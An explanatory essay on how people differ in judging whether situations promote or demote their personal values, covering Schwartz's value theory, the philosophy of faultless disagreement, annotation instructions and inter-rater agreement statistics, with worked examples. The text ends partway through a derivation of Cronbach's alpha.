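# How People Differ in Judging What a Situation Does to Their Values, and Whether One Model Can Predict for All of Them

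## What a personal value judgement is, and where two people can differ

Personal values are the broad goals that people treat as important across their lives, such as safety, honesty or enjoyment. A personal value judgement is a person's decision about whether a situation, their own or someone else's, helps one of these goals, hinders it or makes no difference. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport in 1931. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because designers of advice software want to predict how a suggestion would affect the things a user cares about. They usually train a model on answers pooled from many people. Because people disagree, such a model may be wrong about many of them, however much data it has.

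*Does Personalization Help?* (Kola, Isufaj and Jonker, 2022) tested a model of this kind on eight readers. It gives the example of playing cards with friends, which some people feel promotes enjoyment of life and others feel demotes it. Suppose Ruth and Daniel play cards together one evening. Ruth says the evening promoted her enjoyment of life, and Daniel says it demoted his. Neither is necessarily careless or mistaken. Whether one model can predict both judgements depends on why Ruth and Daniel disagree.

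### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the research below relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define basic values as "trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and guide how a person or a group lives. A trans-situational goal applies across settings, so caring about success in general qualifies, but wanting to win tonight's game is too specific. Schwartz (2022) adds that people use values as standards for judging actions and events, usually without noticing, and become aware of them when a choice brings two cherished values into conflict.

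The original theory has ten values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence, which covers benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Hedonism, defined as pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself, includes enjoyment of life and shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. A card game on a holy day might serve hedonism but go against tradition, two values that Schwartz says conflict nearly everywhere.

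The boundaries between the ten values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour wheel, a continuum that can be divided into as many named parts as the purpose requires. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 values and tested the finer division on 6,059 people in ten countries. One reason was that the old value of security covered both personal safety and the stability of society. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who prized societal security were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, whereas personal security did not predict that opinion. Two people could therefore have reported caring equally about "security" while caring about different things. The revision kept hedonism as one value, with pleasure as its single component.

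### Caring about a value and having it served

Value importance is how much a person cares about a value in general. Value impact is whether, and how much, a particular situation promotes or demotes that value for them. *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values* (Kola, Jonker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a choice between pizza and salad for dinner. Someone may care a great deal about having an exciting life, but that value will probably be irrelevant to the choice. Health is relevant, because salad is supposed to promote it and pizza can demote it.

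Researchers commonly record impact with three labels. A situation promotes a value if it helps the person achieve it, demotes the value if it prevents them from achieving it, and otherwise does not affect it. In the Delft data behind the card example, people described situations from their own lives and rated the effect on their values with a slider running from −10 (fully demotes) to 10 (fully promotes). Kola and colleagues then counted −10 to −4 as "demotes", −3 to 3 as "does not affect" and 4 to 10 as "promotes". This grouping makes prediction easier, but it separates a 3 from a 4 and treats a 4 the same as a 10.

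Psychologists have a related concept, subjective value fulfilment, which is how far people feel they can attain what they desire. Oppenheim-Weller and Kurman introduced it in *Value fulfillment and bicultural identity integration*, in research on people with more than one social identity. In 2018 they and Roccas compared fulfilment with importance in nine samples. According to *Value fulfillment and well-being* (Hanel, Tunç and colleagues, 2023), fulfilment of each of the ten values went with higher well-being in that work, and it mattered more than importance did. The results for importance are less consistent. *Values and Subjective Well-Being* (Schwartz and Sortheix, 2018) reviewed eight studies in which people who valued self-direction, stimulation or benevolence highly tended to be better off and people who valued power highly tended to be worse off, but the results for achievement,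 tradition and security were mixed. This is roughly what one should expect, because importance measures what people want, and someone can value pleasure highly while experiencing little of it.

Hanel and colleagues ran a nine-day diary study of 184 people in Europe, India and Türkiye, which gave 1,434 daily observations. Each evening the participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had acted on five of the values, and answered seven questions about mood, stress, sleep and the like. People who had fulfilled self-direction more on one day reported more positive well-being on the next (a coefficient of 0.11). The coefficients for conformity and hedonism were 0.06 and 0.05, and fulfilling hedonism was also associated with less negative well-being the next day (−0.06). These effects are small. People who reported more positive well-being on one day also fulfilled achievement (0.17) and stimulation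 (0.12) more on the next.

The researchers expected fulfilling a value to matter more to people who prized it. They found no sign of this in any of ten tests, though 184 people is a small sample for detecting such an interaction. For a designer, this means a list of someone's priorities is a poor substitute for knowing how their days go. But the diary evidence gives only indirect support for measuring value impact, because participants judged their own conduct over a whole day. Daniel could have had a bad time at cards on a day when he did nothing against his enjoyment of life.

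### Four places where Ruth and Daniel may part

Perhaps Daniel cares less about enjoyment than Ruth does. Such differences are mostly between individuals, since country of origin accounts for only about 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in value importance. They should not change the impact label, because an evening can promote a value that someone ranks last, but a person who is indifferent to enjoyment may well answer "does not affect". To avoid this, importance can be measured separately with a questionnaire and used after the impact has been predicted. Kola and colleagues describe an agent that infers that a party would promote pleasure and a workshop would promote capability. It makes the same predictions for every user, but suggests the party to a user who prefers pleasure and the workshop to one who prefers capability.

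They may also mean different things by "enjoyment of life". Ruth is thinking of laughter and company, and Daniel of quiet and a good book. Psychologists call the concrete acts and situations through which a person understands or expresses a value its instantiations. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list typical situations in which a given value matters, covering 23 values in all. Only seven examples were given by at least half of the respondents in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India, where the researchers thought the quality of the answers was low. One of these examples was spending time with friends, which 21 of 36 Brazilians and 25 of 37 Britons listed for pleasure. That is very close to the card evening, yet more than a third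 of these respondents did not list it.

People who don't think of an example may still accept it, though. In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave 677 Brazilian and British students a set of examples and asked which of six values each one best fitted. For 86 of the 137 examples, students in both countries clearly favoured the intended value over any other answer. There were large disagreements on only five, including travelling, which 84 per cent of the Brazilians matched to pleasure and 75 per cent of the British matched to freedom. People seem to recognise one another's examples far better than they produce the same ones. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build one model for everybody, but the students could only say which value an act promotes, not that it demotes one. Where meanings do differ, the easiest remedy is to print a definition beside the question. If Daniel still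 uses his own sense of the word, the model has to learn that sense from his answers.

Third, the two may read the situation differently. Kola and colleagues imagine a user called Alice who is out with friends when some people she dislikes join the group. The activity, place and time haven't changed, but the evening may now demote pleasure. Similarly, Daniel may have noticed a quarrel starting that Ruth missed.

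Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, show that the same value can lead to opposite judgements, depending on how people read the situation. They use the term value-instantiating belief for a person's belief that a given act serves or harms a given value, and they changed these beliefs experimentally in 1,724 people. One story concerned an immigrant applying for a job in IT. In the group whose version mentioned the discrimination he had met, people who cared more about equality and justice were more favourable to hiring him (0.46 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of importance). In the group whose version mentioned accusations of sexual harassment instead, people who cared more about these values were less favourable (−0.32). Because the facts of the story differed between the groups, the result is better evidence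 about how people read a situation than about what they take a value to mean.

Another of their stories asked people whether they would share a ride with a stranger. Among people who prized personal security, those who read a neutral version with no details about the driver's habits disliked the idea about as much (−0.31) as those who read that the driver seemed to have been partying before the trip (−0.28). Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that the participants relied on what they already believed about trusting strangers. A short description such as "played cards with friends" leaves readers at least as much to fill in. If people differ because they read it differently, the remedy is a fuller description that says who was there, how they got on and whether they played for money. If Ruth and Daniel would agree once they had the same facts, a model can serve both without knowing which one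 it is predicting for.

Finally, the evening may affect them differently. Both care about enjoyment, both mean pleasure by it, and both would describe the evening as friendly, noisy and a little competitive. But Ruth comes home cheerful, while Daniel doesn't, because he hates losing or because a roomful of people wears him out. Kola and colleagues discuss this case in the 2022 paper, where they suppose that everyone could describe the card game in similar terms and still disagree about its effect. The model needs information about Daniel, either facts (he is a bad loser) or his answers about other evenings, because a clearer question or a fuller description of the evening won't settle the disagreement.

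The last two cases are hard to separate clearly. Alice's dislike of the newcomers is a fact as much about Alice as about the evening, and whether it counts as part of the situation depends on what the researchers chose to write down. One label from each person is also not enough to tell which of the four explanations is right, because several of them could lead Ruth to answer "promotes" and Daniel to answer "demotes".

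### Shared, personal and partly shared models

A shared model gives every person the same prediction for a given description. It can distinguish a friendly game from a tense one if the description includes that difference, but its single label for the card evening must be wrong for either Ruth or Daniel. The advantage is that it can learn from everyone's answers at once and works for new users before they answer any questions.

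A personal model is fitted only to one person's answers. Daniel's could easily predict that card games spoil his evenings if he had already judged enough similar evenings to show the pattern. With only a few of his answers, the model would have little data to predict from, and answers from Ruth or anyone else would not help.

A partly shared model has one structure, fitted to everyone's answers, and a few settings fitted to each person. The pooled answers might show that people's enjoyment of a card game usually depends on the company, the competition and the money at stake. A few of Daniel's answers would then be enough to set how much competition adds to his enjoyment or takes away from it. That setting would cover his being a bad loser. But if the game bothers him because it reminds him of a brother he no longer speaks to, the shared structure probably doesn't include that factor, and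 only a model built from his own answers could pick it up.

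## Choosing the question to put to people

All of these models learn from people's answers, so researchers must choose a question before they choose a model. A small change in wording can determine whether two different answers conflict. Suppose Ruth writes a few lines about the card evening. Researchers might ask her, Daniel or people who weren't there any of these four questions.

| Question | Can one person's "yes" and another's "no" both be true? | Why |
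|---|---|---|
| Did the evening promote your enjoyment of life? | Yes | Each answer is about a different person |
| Did it promote the writer's enjoyment of life? | No | Both answers are about Ruth |
| Would it promote most people's enjoyment of life? | No, if both have the same people in mind | Both answers are about one population |
| Was it an enjoyable evening? | Philosophers disagree | The question doesn't say whose enjoyment counts |

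When the question is about *your* enjoyment, Ruth and Daniel are each answering about themselves, so her "yes" doesn't contradict his "no". Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, imagines one speaker saying "I desire this" and another replying "That isn't so, for I don't". They think they are contradicting each other only because they are confused about pronouns. The evening therefore has a separate correct label for each person, and either of them can still get their own wrong by misreading the question or misremembering the evening.

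When the question is about the writer, Daniel has to say whether Ruth enjoyed herself. If he says "no" and she did, he is wrong, even if he was miserable himself. There is one correct label, which researchers can usually check against the writer's own rating. If readers disagree, some of them have misjudged her, perhaps because she left too much out of her few lines.

The question about most people also has one correct answer, though it is harder to find. Stevenson describes two men who disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. Their own attitudes to the tax may be the same, and a vote would show who is right. Similarly, Ruth may love cards and believe that most people don't. Researchers need to name the population, because an answer about students in Brazil doesn't conflict with one about pensioners in Britain. Even then, "yes" could be the correct label when only 51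 people in 100 would enjoy the evening, so a model that always gave the correct label would still be wrong about how the other 49 would feel.

### Whether "enjoyable" has one right answer

Suppose Ruth says that the evening was enjoyable and Daniel says that it wasn't. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short proof that this is impossible. If the evening was enjoyable, Daniel believes something untrue, and if it wasn't, Ruth does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Besides ordinary logic, the proof relies only on the principle that believing something untrue is a mistake and the truism that "the evening was enjoyable" is true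 exactly when the evening was enjoyable.

Realists accept the conclusion. The proof is their best argument, because anyone who rejects it has to give up something that looks obvious. They think the evening has one correct label, but a majority vote may not reveal it because most people could be wrong.

The main objection is that people don't treat these disputes as a sign that someone has made an error. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of two diners who agree to leave a 12 per cent tip but arrive at different amounts. At least one of them has miscalculated or used a faulty phone. By contrast, nobody expects Daniel to go back over the card evening to find his error. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) argues that if deliciousness or funniness were wholly objective, most people would have to be bad at detecting it, much as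 colour-blind people are bad at telling red from green. Yet people call food delicious with none of the caution that colour-blind people show about colours.

Some philosophers defend a softer version, in which one party is wrong but not to blame. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, revives a position Crispin Wright once held, that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and reason without fault, even though only one of them is right. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, also argues that someone can follow the norms of good belief and still believe something false. Kölbel finds this puzzling. If the mistaken person knew everything relevant and reasoned flawlessly, it is hard to see how they reached a false belief, and if the evidence left the matter open, they should have withheld judgment.

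Contextualists avoid the proof's conclusion by denying that Ruth and Daniel disagree. They take "enjoyable" to refer implicitly to the speaker or the speaker's group, so Ruth has said that she enjoyed the evening and Daniel has said that he didn't. This explains why both are so ready to judge from their own experience. But it also means that they don't contradict each other, and MacFarlane compares them to one person who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". Yet "No, it wasn't, it was dreary" is a natural reply to "It was an enjoyable evening" and a very odd reply to "I enjoyed it".

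Kölbel also objects that believing Matisse is better than Picasso is not the same as believing that one prefers Matisse. Someone might hold both beliefs on Monday, then look at more paintings and decide on Wednesday that the first belief was false, although the second was true at the time. He couldn't consistently say this if the two beliefs were the same. Daniel might likewise decide that the evening was enjoyable after all and that he had been in a bad mood.

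Contextualism could be repaired by saying that the word refers to a standard shared by everyone in the conversation. MacFarlane replies that people also disagree across conversations, as he now disagrees with his ten-year-old self, who thought fish sticks were delicious. The repair helps even less with survey data, because raters who work alone have no conversation in which to set a standard. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue instead that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree about how to use it. Ruth and Daniel would then be negotiating over what deserves to be called "enjoyable". Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. Either way, a contextualist has little use for a single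 label based on the majority answer, because on that view Ruth, Daniel and the other raters are each answering about their own standard.

Relativists try to keep the disagreement without saying that anyone is mistaken. Kölbel changes the principle about mistakes so that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. Ruth and Daniel can then believe contradictory things without either being mistaken. Mistakes are still possible, because Kölbel suggests that someone who reacts badly to anchovies can't have a perspective from which anchovies are tasty. By the same reasoning, Daniel would be mistaken if he hated the evening and called it enjoyable.

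MacFarlane thinks that real disagreement takes more than this. If one person says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and another says at three that he isn't, they needn't disagree, because Joe may have stood up. Ruth and Daniel might likewise not disagree if each answer is measured only against the speaker's own taste. MacFarlane therefore makes the accuracy of a judgement depend on the taste of whoever assesses it. Ruth's "yes" is accurate and Daniel's "no" inaccurate by her standard, the reverse is true by his, and no one's standard makes both accurate. He suggests that people treat differences in taste as disagreements because disagreement is uncomfortable and pushes them towards shared tastes.

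*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* objects that a disagreement of this kind, unlike an ordinary one, never makes it rational for either party to change their mind. If relativism is right, an answer is correct only relative to an assessor. We should then judge a model that serves Daniel by his standard, and its score against the majority's answers measures how well it meets someone else's.

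On Stevenson's account, the conflict may not be about beliefs at all. He distinguishes disagreement in belief, where two people's beliefs can't both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they want things that can't both happen and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. For instance, Mr Smith wants to invite his old poker-playing friends to a party, and Mrs Smith wants only fashionable guests. Stevenson thinks people use value words mainly to change attitudes, whereas older views treated those words as descriptions. If Ruth calls the evening enjoyable because she wants another one next Friday, and Daniel calls it dreary to get out of it, they disagree in attitude even if they agree on everything that happened. If neither minds what the other feels, they don't disagree in this sense.

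The best argument for Stevenson's account is that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about value. A union and a company may agree about the cost of living but disagree about wages. The union will also drop the argument once the company favours a rise, even if they still differ about the cost of living. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, give the usual objection that if value judgements are more like desires than beliefs, it is puzzling that people think of conflicts between them as disagreements. *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman* grants that there is a kind of disagreement when one person wants to see a film and another the ballet, but finds a more robust kind when two people argue about whether a food is tasty. On Stevenson's account, a single label for the card evening would largely record a decision, such as a compromise about next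 Friday, and raters couldn't simply get it right or wrong.

More examples are unlikely to settle the matter. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* points out that philosophers have taken the same appearances as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. Researchers can avoid the problem by not asking whether the evening was enjoyable. Some raters would answer for themselves, some for the writer and some for people in general, and the labels wouldn't show which. Ordinary fact-finding could settle whether something is "desired by me" or "approved by most people". That is partly why Stevenson rejects these phrases, which he links to Hobbes and Hume, as full definitions of "good", but it is an advantage in a questionnaire.

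### Asking the person who was there or someone who reads about it

First-person judgements come from the people who lived through a situation, who are usually the best source on their own enjoyment. But if everyone rates only their own evenings, a difference between two people's answers may come from the people or from the evenings. To find out whether people judge the same situation differently, researchers usually need observer judgements, in which many raters read one description. Kola and colleagues used observers because collecting enough situations from one user's life would take continuous contact over a long time. They say that properly assessing how subjective these judgements are would require a large set of situations from the same users.

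A reader can answer for the writer, or imagine being in the writer's place and answer for themselves. If Daniel reads that a stranger spent the evening playing cards, he may be right that she loved it and that he would have hated it. The eight Delft readers answered a question that mixed the two, about the effect on "the user" but "from your perspective". For advice software, readers' answers for themselves are closer to what the designer needs to know, but Daniel may be wrong about how he would feel. Asking about the writer is better for testing whether a description contains enough information, because researchers can compare the readers' answers with the writer's own.

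Similar confusion can arise when raters name the values behind a written argument. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) discuss an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One rater might connect it with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security. Both may be right if they were asked which values a reader can find in the argument, but they can't both have given the full answer if they were asked what motivated its author. Homayounirad and colleagues regard such differences as natural, and warn that majority votes and forced consensus can hide them.

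### Inviting the rater's own view or imposing a rule

Instructions also tell raters how much of their own opinion to use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls instructions descriptive if they invite raters' own views, and prescriptive if they ask raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Someone studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data. If researchers don't specify which approach raters should take, they get a mixture that neither captures the range of opinion nor consistently reflects one rule.

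Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on three groups of 20 people, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a short definition.

Average agreement was 73.9 per cent among people giving their own view and 93.7 per cent among those with detailed guidelines. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. The control group, who had a short definition, agreed no more than the people giving their own view, with 72.5 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.15. These two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, so people in the control group were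 probably still relying on their own opinions.

So a printed definition of a line or two may stop Daniel from taking "enjoyment" to mean quiet and a good book, but it probably won't make everyone apply the same standard. Researchers who want a common standard have to write out the difficult cases, which can take many pages; Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines. A definition can also constrain raters more than researchers intend. In a worked example on hate speech, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends a looser definition, with fewer criteria, when raters are to give their own views.

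High agreement under guidelines shows that people can follow a rule, which may have little to do with how they feel. Suppose the rule is that time with friends promotes enjoyment unless the description mentions a quarrel. Daniel can apply it perfectly and agree with everyone else, yet give a label that doesn't match how the situation affects him. Descriptive instructions are therefore better for predicting how situations affect individuals. Prescriptive instructions suit the parts of the task on which people ought to agree, such as whether a description mentions money.

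Descriptive instructions make disagreement harder to interpret. When raters following detailed guidelines disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need rewriting, and researchers can correct either problem. But if Ruth and Daniel are giving their own views, their labels may differ because their views differ or because one of them clicked carelessly, and researchers can't tell which from an agreement score.

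Researchers who collect people's own views also have to decide whose views they want. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They mention a study with 641 raters that covered only 15 examples. The data should also keep each rater's answers separate, because a majority label discards the differences the researchers set out to collect.

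### Rating scales, categories and the cut-off

Even when the question is clear, the answer format can create disagreement. On Kola and colleagues' slider from −10 to 10, "promotes" began at 4. Suppose Ruth and Daniel spend a milder evening together, and she gives it a 4 and he gives it a 3. Their answers are one point apart, but hers is labelled "promotes" and his "does not affect", so a simple measure of agreement counts them as disagreeing. Two people who answered −3 and 3 would count as agreeing, although one felt slightly worse off and the other slightly better off.

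The cut-off can even make Ruth disagree with herself. Suppose researchers ask her to rate the same evening twice, and each time she is equally likely to answer 3 or 4, regardless of her other answer. Her label will change half the time, although her two ratings differ by only half a point on average. Moving the cut-off to 3 would solve the problem for Ruth but create it for anyone who wavers between 2 and 3.

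When people choose between the three labels, each person sets their own cut-offs. Ruth may say "promotes" for any evening that was better than nothing, while Daniel keeps it for memorable ones, so they may label equally strong feelings differently. In the Delft work, the people who described their own situations used the slider, but the eight readers chose between the labels, so the two groups may have had different cut-offs for "promotes".

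Categories are quick to answer and suit software that must decide whether to suggest an evening. But researchers can turn ratings into categories later and can't do the reverse, so it is usually safer to collect ratings, keep the original numbers and check whether the conclusions change when the cut-off moves to 3 or 5. A rating near zero can mean either indifference or mixed feelings. Daniel may answer 0 because cards don't interest him, or because he laughed all evening but lost forty pounds. Asking separately what he liked and disliked would show the difference.

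## Measuring how far people agree

Researchers need a number for how closely the answers match, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose Ruth and Daniel go out together on three evenings, and each rates each evening's effect on their own enjoyment with the slider from −10 to 10. The table shows their ratings and the label for each under Kola and colleagues' cut-offs.

| Evening | Ruth | Daniel |
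|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 5 (promotes) | 3 (does not affect) |
| Film | 1 (does not affect) | −1 (does not affect) |
| Work party | −3 (does not affect) | −5 (demotes) |

Daniel's rating is always two points below Ruth's. They put the evenings in the same order but give the same label to only one of them. Depending on the measure, their agreement ranges from −0.20 to 1, where 1 is perfect. This example uses three evenings to keep the arithmetic short, but a real study would need far more.

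### Measures for labels

Percentage agreement is the number of items that two people label alike, divided by the total number of items. Ruth and Daniel agree only about the film, so they score 1/3, or 33 per cent. But people who label at random also agree some of the time, especially when there are few labels to choose from or one label is very common.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

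κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect by chance if each person used each label as often as they did, but on random evenings. Ruth and Daniel each say "does not affect" two times out of three, so by chance they would both say it 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 of the time. The other labels add nothing to Pe, because only Ruth says "promotes" and only Daniel says "demotes". Kappa is therefore (0.33 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = −0.20. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

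Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. Po is now the share of pairs of raters who agree on an item, averaged over the items, and Pe is calculated from all the raters' labels pooled. Suppose Maya came along each time and gave the same labels as Ruth. All three pairs agree about the film, but only one pair agrees about the dinner and only one about the party, so Po = (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.56. Of the nine labels, two are "promotes", six are "does not affect" and one is "demotes", so Pe = (2/9)² + (6/9)² + (1/9)² = 0.51. Kappa is 0.10.

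In their basic form, both kappas treat all mismatches alike, so "promotes" against "demotes" counts the same as "promotes" against "does not affect". Weighted versions can give partial credit when the two answers are close.

### When one label is rare

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each label 20 evenings as "promotes" or "demotes" and agree on 16 of them, which is 80 per cent. If they both say "promotes" for eight evenings and "demotes" for another eight, and each says "promotes" for two of the remaining four, then each uses "promotes" ten times. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.5, and kappa is 0.6. Now suppose they still agree on 16 evenings, but all 16 shared labels are "promotes", and each says "promotes" for two of the remaining four. Each then uses "promotes" 18 times, so Pe rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, although they agree just as often.

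In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three raters judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to its situation. Pairs of raters agreed 90.3 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.073. If the raters had just two options, these figures imply that one option made up about 94 per cent of their answers, so two people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed nearly 90 per cent of the time.

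Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out the case against kappa. Two raters may say "promotes" nearly every time because they correctly see that nearly every evening was enjoyable, but kappa treats their agreement as chance. The calculation also assumes that raters are always guessing, which they aren't. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares kappa with alternatives such as the AC1 index, which estimates chance agreement differently. In a case where kappa was negative, AC1 was very close to the percentage agreement.

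For advice software, though, the low kappa in the lopsided example is a useful warning. Daniel disagreed whenever Ruth said "demotes", and the software most needs to avoid evenings that spoil someone's enjoyment. AC1 would hide this disagreement. It is safest to report percentage agreement alongside kappa and then look at each label separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* also recommends. For instance, researchers can count how often Daniel says "demotes" when Ruth does, which is eight times out of ten in the balanced example and never in the lopsided one.

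### Measures for ratings

Krippendorff's alpha works with ratings as well as labels, with any number of raters, and when some raters have skipped some items. It compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement that would arise if the answers were shuffled among the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings, disagreement usually means the squared difference between two answers. Ruth and Daniel are two points apart on every evening, so the observed disagreement is 4. If we ignore which evening each rating belongs to and compare all six ratings, the average squared difference is 28. Alpha is 1 − 4/28 = 0.86. For labels, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. *Krippendorff’s Alpha*, part of an online statistics guide, puts the lowest acceptable alpha at 0.667.

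The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the evenings:

ICC = evenings / (evenings + raters + remainder)

Each term is a variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The average ratings for the three evenings are 4, 0 and −4, which have a variance of 16. Ruth's average is 1 and Daniel's is −1, which gives the raters a variance of 2. The remainder is 0 because the gap between their ratings is the same every evening. (When the remainder isn't 0, part of it adds to the variances of the averages, and statistical software subtracts that part.) The ICC is 16 / (16 + 2 + 0) = 0.89. This version measures absolute agreement. A consistency version leaves out the raters' variance, so that a habit of rating high or low doesn't count as disagreement, and gives 16 / (16 + 0) = 1.

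Rank correlation uses only the order in which two people place the items. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the gap between the two ranks that an item receives. Ruth and Daniel rank the evenings identically, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. If Daniel had preferred the film to the dinner, two of the gaps would be 1 and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The ordinary correlation, r, uses the sizes of the ratings as well as their order, but it too ignores a constant gap between two people.

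The right measure of agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest items, while comparing items with a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Software that only has to choose between the dinner and the film could serve both Ruth and Daniel, since both preferred the dinner. Software that suggests only evenings rated 4 or more should suggest the dinner to Ruth and nothing to Daniel.

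### Agreement about the values in a text

The largest sets of value labels concern written arguments. For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), three people labelled each of 5,270 arguments for 54 values. For each value, they judged whether the arguer might justify the point by saying, for example, that it is good to be creative or to have pleasure. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the values, was .49. A follow-up, *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024), added 4,780 arguments with the same method and 13 of the original 27 main raters, and reported an overall alpha of .41.

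Both figures are well below .667. Percentage agreement would have looked excellent, because most values are absent from most arguments. In the American part of the first dataset, the final labels included pleasure for only 3.9 per cent of the 5,020 arguments. Two people who each said "yes" to pleasure at random at that rate would agree 92.5 per cent of the time.

These raters were judging what an arguer might have in mind, so their disagreement doesn't show that they hold different values themselves. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and say that raters sometimes confused one value with another. Haste may also have contributed, since raters spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value.

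Agreement was worse in a smaller exercise, which Pretnar Žagar describes in *Agree to Disagree* on the University of Helsinki's website. Colleagues on a research project labelled 140 parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI, 20 for each of seven language groups. They saw only the sentences about AI and chose up to three values per speech from a list of 67. For the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, the only ones with more than one rater, agreement was poor on Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and a measure of overlap between the chosen sets. The one exception was a "fair" kappa, just above 0.2, for the Finnish speeches.

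One of Pretnar Žagar's four explanations is the length of the list. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three values out of 67, so two people choosing a combination at random would have about a 0.002 per cent chance of matching exactly. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because the measures counted partial overlap, and kappa and alpha already allow for chance. A long list probably lowers agreement more because many of its values are close in meaning, which is another of the four explanations. If one rater chooses "compassion" and another "empathy", the measures count this as a disagreement even though the two raters hardly differ.

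Raters also differed in how readily they gave a label. One abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, while another found values in most of those 7. Finally, the instructions didn't specify whose values to label. In one speech, a British MP who hates driving tells colleagues who enjoy it to think of people like her when they oppose driverless cars. A rater could reasonably list her values, which might be progress and convenience, or her opponents' values, which might be autonomy and safety.

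The exercise used so few speeches that it is weak evidence about how far people can agree in general. But *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty among five people who labelled the same 50 comments on energy policy. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for topics and only 0.01 for values.

Detailed instructions can increase agreement. For *MAVEN* (2026), eight raters scored 600 combinations of images and text on societal values such as peace and justice. Their scoring guide had 12 specific indicators for each value, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that raters with long guidelines agree more in their ratings, though not necessarily in their own views.

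### Mistaking Cronbach's alpha for agreement

The most common error in this kind of work is to measure agreement with a different alpha, Cronbach's. It was originally made for tests, where it estimates how reliable a total score is across many questions, and it is normally higher for longer tests. Researchers measuring agreement often substitute raters for questions. Alpha then estimates how reliable the average of all their ratings is, so it rises as researchers add raters, even if any two people agree no better than before.

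The effect follows from the formula. In the form given by SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, it is

α = k c / (v + (k − 1) c)

Here k is the number of raters, v is the average variance of one rater's answers, and c is the average covariance between two raters, which measures how far their answers rise and fall together. If all raters spread their answers about equally widely, c/v is the average correlation between two of them. Call this r. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v gives

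α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

To find r, multiply both sides by the bottom of the fraction, which gives α + (k − 1) α r = k r. Then collect the terms in r, so that α = r × (k − (k − 1) α), and divide:

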